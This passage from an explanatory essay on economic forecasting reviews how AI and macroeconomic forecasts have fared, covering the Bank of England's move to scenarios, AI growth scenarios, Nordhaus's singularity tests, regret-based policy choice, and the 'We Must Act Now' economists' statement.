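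The scenario has matched events outside the laboratories less closely. In it, China's government merges its companies' AI projects in mid-2026, but the group found no sign of this. The largest numerical error was again in public concern about technology, which barely changed in the chosen survey. The group was more accurate about how far China's best models trail America's, predicting a gap of about six months against an estimated seven.

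Authors who grade their own work may be lenient, but this group published its calculations and reported its misses. Its expected dates have been less stable than its grades. The group postponed those dates by years during 2025, then brought forward its median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work by about a year and a half, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

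Bolder predictions have failed outright. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which it rates mostly false, and an offer by the programmer Victor Taelin to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have human-level AI by the end of that year. People have made such errors for decades. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, who are in short supply in the United States.

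These failures count against people who announce a date for an upheaval, but they don't show that expecting slow progress is safe. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) forecast in mid-January how long METR's time horizon would be by the end of the year, and by early March that forecast already looked too conservative.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Almost all of these results cover a few years, or a single technology over a decade or two, but economists and futurists disagree about forecasts for whole economies in 2040 or 2050. Large numbers of tests can also make the evidence seem more extensive than it is. Under Farmer and Lafond's procedure, one series of 34 yearly prices yields 406 forecasts, but they overlap so much that a single lucky or unlucky decade affects most of them.

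The familiar examples are a biased sample. People often cite solar power because the official projections were so wrong. They less often mention nuclear power, for which American experts' cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, as Farmer and Lafond note. A fair comparison of the two approaches would need a list of forecasts chosen before anyone knew the outcomes, and nobody has such a list for long-range economic scenarios.

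Accuracy on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate forecasters on the questions resolved so far did not clearly differ in their views on the risk of human extinction.

Some scenarios were not meant to be scored as forecasts. The absence of a nuclear war does not mean that Kahn's accounts of one failed, and a warning that people act on will look wrong afterwards. It is fair to grade the pace of AI 2027, because Lifland told AXRP that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Since August 2026, though, the group has forecast only what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows AI down and the milestones come late, anyone scoring the forecast would have to estimate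 how fast AI could have developed.

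## Using a baseline and scenarios together

Central banks must set interest rates and ministries must plan budgets long before anyone can check how accurate a forecast for 2040 was. Some institutions now publish a baseline alongside scenarios. In *Time to build a new practice of foresight for national economies?*, O’Mahony, Luukkanen and colleagues (2024) describe short-term economic forecasting and long-term scenario analysis as separate branches and argue that economic policy needs both.

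### The Bank of England after 2023

The Bank of England badly underestimated British inflation after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2023 it asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that other central banks had made errors of similar size, so he did not single out the Bank's forecasters. He was more critical of the way staff built each forecast by making small changes to the last one, which he called incrementalism, and of their use of ad hoc judgements to cover problems in the models. Both practices could hide a change in the structure of the economy.

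The central forecast also assumed that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected, even when the rate-setting committee disagreed with that path. So readers had to work out the committee's intentions from the inflation forecast.

Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England add scenarios to its central forecast. The Bank could use them to compare policies, estimate the effect of a risk such as higher energy prices, or show what would happen if its policy committee were wrong about how the economy works. Scenarios could also help it distinguish between the causes of past forecast errors. He advised the Bank to drop its fan charts, which show bands of probability around a forecast. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations, and named AI as a structural change that might make its old approach less reliable.

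By that October, committee members had begun to explain their views through scenarios (Robinson, *BOE's New Scenarios Risk Clouding Rate Message*). In January 2026 the Bank of England began a regular study of its past errors with its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), trying to separate faults in the models from shocks nobody could have foreseen. Then in April the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Committee member Taylor (2026), in the speech *Central reservations*, recalls only one other such case in recent memory, in May 2020, and even then the Bank gave a single best guess.

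The April scenarios differed mainly in how long an energy shock would last and how much it would raise inflation. According to ActionForex's *Bank of England Review*, none of them included an outright recession. The Bank's governor put most weight on the middle scenario but avoided giving probabilities. Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* reports that former committee members support the approach and think it suits uncertain times. Taylor argues that the central forecast still has an important role. He has a good case, because a committee that must choose one interest rate has to weigh the scenarios somehow, and its choice is harder to check if it doesn't publish the weights. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November does give an expected path for inflation, which rises to around 5 percent by mid-2027 and then falls.

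How much the reform has fixed depends on what caused the original forecast errors. Taylor says that changes in energy prices and other global factors explain much of the largest error. If so, energy scenarios address the main problem. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* suggests another cause was that the Bank relied too heavily on people continuing to expect low inflation. An energy scenario run through a model with that assumption would repeat the mistake, so the Bank would have to vary the assumption to expose it.

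### Alternatives too close to the baseline

A set of scenarios can look cautious and still miss a structural break. CBO's five-year growth projection from 1996 was 2.1 percentage points too low, so high and low scenarios set one point above and below it would also have missed the actual growth rate.

The AI scenarios of Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, have the same weakness. *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026) describes three settings that users of the firm's world model can change: the share of tasks that generative AI could do, the share of those tasks for which firms adopt it, and whether it replaces workers or helps them. In the baseline, AI raises American productivity by 3.5 percent over ten years and 4.5 percent in the long run. Published long-run estimates range from about 1 to more than 12 percent. The last column of the table compounds the growth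 rates over ten years.

| Scenario | What differs from the baseline | World growth in the 2030s | World output after ten years, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 2.4% a year | – |
| AI Breakthrough | Firms adopt AI faster | About 3% | 6% higher |
| AI Disruption | Fast adoption, but displaced workers struggle to find new jobs | 2.8% | 4% higher |
| AI Disappointment | Slower adoption and smaller gains | About 2.2% | 2% lower |

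The scenarios are useful for questions about jobs. Breakthrough and Disruption differ by only 0.2 percentage points of growth, but structural unemployment rises in one and not in the other, which matters a great deal to a labour ministry. The scenarios are of little use for judging whether growth could speed up permanently, because adoption follows an S-curve and growth returns towards its baseline rate as adoption nears its ceiling. None of the three settings represents AI speeding up research, so the range of 2.2 to 3 percent can't be read as the full range of growth that AI might produce.

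In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in 2025, Wynne and Derr chart American output per person since 1870 and extend it to 2050 under four scenarios. The first continues the trend, and the second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. In the third, a benign singularity, machines learn to produce everything and output rises steeply. In the fourth, machines turn against people, humanity dies out and output falls to zero. Wynne and Derr see little evidence for either of the last two scenarios.

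Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objects that the two extreme lines aren't based on any model or regression. That is true, and Wynne and Derr call the lines hypothetical. But a budget office that never draws such a line is also making a claim, with no more evidence, about what could happen.

The chart's larger fault is that it shows nothing between a small gain and unlimited wealth. Wynne and Derr took their 0.3 points from the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that runs up to 3.0, with a median of 1.5. Over ten years, 0.3 points leave output per person 3 percent above trend, 1.5 points about 16 percent and 3.0 points about 34 percent. The chart also doesn't show how the economy would get from the trend to either extreme, so nobody could use it to recognise that such a shift had begun.

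### Nordhaus's tests

A forecaster can keep a baseline and still name in advance the evidence that would justify leaving it. William Nordhaus, the economist who had criticised *The Limits to Growth*, proposed such evidence for an economic singularity, which he dated from the moment growth passes 20 percent a year. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a revised draft of a paper he published in 2021, starts from a model in which all technical progress improves computers and software, and labour stands for everything else:

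output growth = capital share × (improvement in capital + growth in its amount) + labour share × labour growth

Suppose that capital improves by 10 percent a year, its amount grows by 15 percent a year, and labour does not grow. Output then grows by 10 percent a year if capital earns 40 percent of income, and by 20 percent a year if it earns 80 percent.

The capital share rises in this model only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. Firms then respond to cheaper computing by using so much more of it that it takes up a growing part of their costs. If the elasticity is below one, the share shrinks, and output eventually grows no faster than labour. Nordhaus simulated an elasticity of 1.25 with capital improving by 10 percent a year. Growth was unremarkable for about 70 years, then exploded. Wages did too, even as labour's share of income fell towards zero.

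He derived five tests from this model and added a sixth for gains that official statistics miss. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of these tests in a set of 12 indicators that it updates every month.

| What should rise before or during a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's reading, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution, to above one | Ambiguous, close to one | Dropped, too hard to measure |
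| Productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital relative to output | Negative | Dropped, because it could move either way |
| Computers and software as a share of capital | Positive | Mild or strong, on three measures |
| Productivity that statistics miss | Negative | Dropped for now, too hard to measure |

Nordhaus estimated how far off the singularity was by extending the two positive trends. Capital's share was rising by about half a percentage point a year, which would take it to 80 percent around 2100, and the trend in the share of computers and software put the singularity more than a century away. His conclusion that the singularity was not near was reasonable given his data, but the dates are weak evidence. In his own model, the capital share rises faster as capital builds up faster, so extending the early trend in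 a straight line will give too late a date.

The Stanford researchers rate six of their 12 indicators neutral, four mild and two strong, and see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". They compare each indicator with the range they would expect if its trend had gone flat in 2010, and rate anything in the top 5 percent of that range strong. An indicator can therefore earn a strong rating without speeding up, if it keeps rising at its old pace. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have done this, continuing long trends that Nordhaus already knew about.

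The indicators would also react at very different times, and interest rates could move years before growth does. The Stanford researchers rate interest rates as mild evidence, though the bond-market studies of AI releases show that rates are hard to interpret.

Investment would come next, since firms have to build data centres and power stations before they can use them to produce more. Electricity generation has picked up slightly, and information equipment has regained the share of business equipment it last had in the early 2000s. A high share can be a false alarm, because the earlier peak followed the dot-com boom and American productivity growth slowed a few years later.

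Capital's share of income would rise as machines took over the work, but housing and measurement errors can also raise it. A more specific sign is the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier in the supply chain. If that share reached 100 percent, machines would be making machines without people. So far it is flat or falling slightly.

Growth in output and productivity would be the last indicator to change, and a modest rise could take many years to distinguish from chance. The earliest signs of a research feedback loop would probably appear inside AI companies, in the share of research that AI does and in AI's effect on the pace of progress. The Stanford researchers leave out these early signs because they consider them too speculative, so their indicators are more useful for confirming a transformation than for warning of one.

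### Choosing a policy that works in several futures

In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed a way to make decisions without first agreeing on a forecast. Their method starts with the policies, whereas analysts usually predict the future and then find the best policy for it. They used a computer model to test each policy in thousands of possible futures and find the ones in which it failed. They then changed the policy to deal with the failures and tested it again. A robust policy does tolerably well across most of the futures, even if some other policy would do better in any given one.

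One study measured a policy's failure by regret, the gap between what the policy achieves in some future and what the best policy for that future would have achieved. Its main example was the choice of environmental policy for the coming century. Fixed policies tended to fail badly in some futures. A policy that set a target for cutting pollution, but relaxed it if the costs turned out too high, did much better.

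The same approach can help the labour ministry decide how to prepare office workers for AI. Suppose it can pay for retraining, set up income support that starts automatically when unemployment passes a chosen level, or combine the support with half the retraining. The illustrative figures below give the benefit minus the cost, in billions of dollars.

| Policy (illustrative figures) | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Largest regret |
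|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8 | −6 | 26 |
| Automatic income support | −1 | 20 | 9 |
| Support with half the retraining | 3 | 17 | 5 |

Retraining is best if progress is slow, but it loses money if AI takes over the jobs people are training for before they finish their courses. Income support costs a little to set up and then pays out only when people need it. Combining the two is not the best choice in either future, but its largest regret (how far its result falls short of the best choice's) is smaller than that of any other option.

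The best choice still depends somewhat on the probability of rapid progress. The economists in the 2026 survey put it at 14 percent on average. At that probability, retraining alone is worth $6.0 billion on average and the combination $5.0 billion. At 20 percent, the combination is worth more, $5.8 billion compared with $5.2 billion, and it remains the best of the three until the probability reaches 57 percent. A ministry whose advisers disagree about whether the chance is 14 or 20 percent therefore risks little by choosing the combination, whereas retraining alone would leave it $23 billion worse off if progress turned out to be rapid.

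Retraining also requires the ministry to know which jobs are at risk. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure to AI. The measures differed most for the jobs that people most often describe as threatened, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. Automatic support avoids this problem, because it responds to job losses wherever they happen and whatever causes them.

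A full analysis would replace the two columns with thousands of futures, and some of them would reveal a fault in the support scheme. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, for example, cognitive workers' pay falls sharply but few of them are unemployed. A scheme that pays out only when unemployment is high would give them nothing. The ministry could fix this by tying payments to earnings as well, an option it might have missed if it had planned only for a baseline in which pay keeps rising.

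The method still requires someone to decide which futures to include. If the ministry cares only about the largest regret, a single far-fetched disaster can dominate the choice, and setting that disaster aside means judging its probability too low to matter. Running a model thousands of times doesn't help if growth returns to 2 percent in every run.

### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 a group of economists called for this kind of preparation without agreeing on a forecast. They said that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They mentioned large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards as possible results. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such a change and to build institutions that "steer AI in a direction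 that complements humans and benefits society".

Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which had more than 200 signatories at its release, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later it had close to 2,000, according to Axios (2026), including Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and the former technology executive Eric Schmidt. Some signatories have a stake in the industry. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic.

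Daron Acemoglu also signed, despite his low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. These positions are compatible because the statement is only about what AI "may" and "could" do. His reason for signing also doesn't depend on fast growth. He thinks the industry's pursuit of human-level AI is aimed at displacing people from meaningful work, and AI could do that while raising output very little.

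John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, criticized the statement for asking policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and said that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Other critics warned that governments trying to prevent unknown risks could block large gains in living standards.

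The statement is open to this criticism because it is vague, giving no probabilities and naming no policies. That vagueness helped people with very different views to sign it. Cochrane's objection is strong against officials who try to direct AI research, since they would have to guess which systems will help workers and which will replace them. It is weaker against collecting better data on AI's effects, or against income support that begins only when earnings fall. A government can set those up without knowing which forecast is right, and would lose little if the transformation never came.
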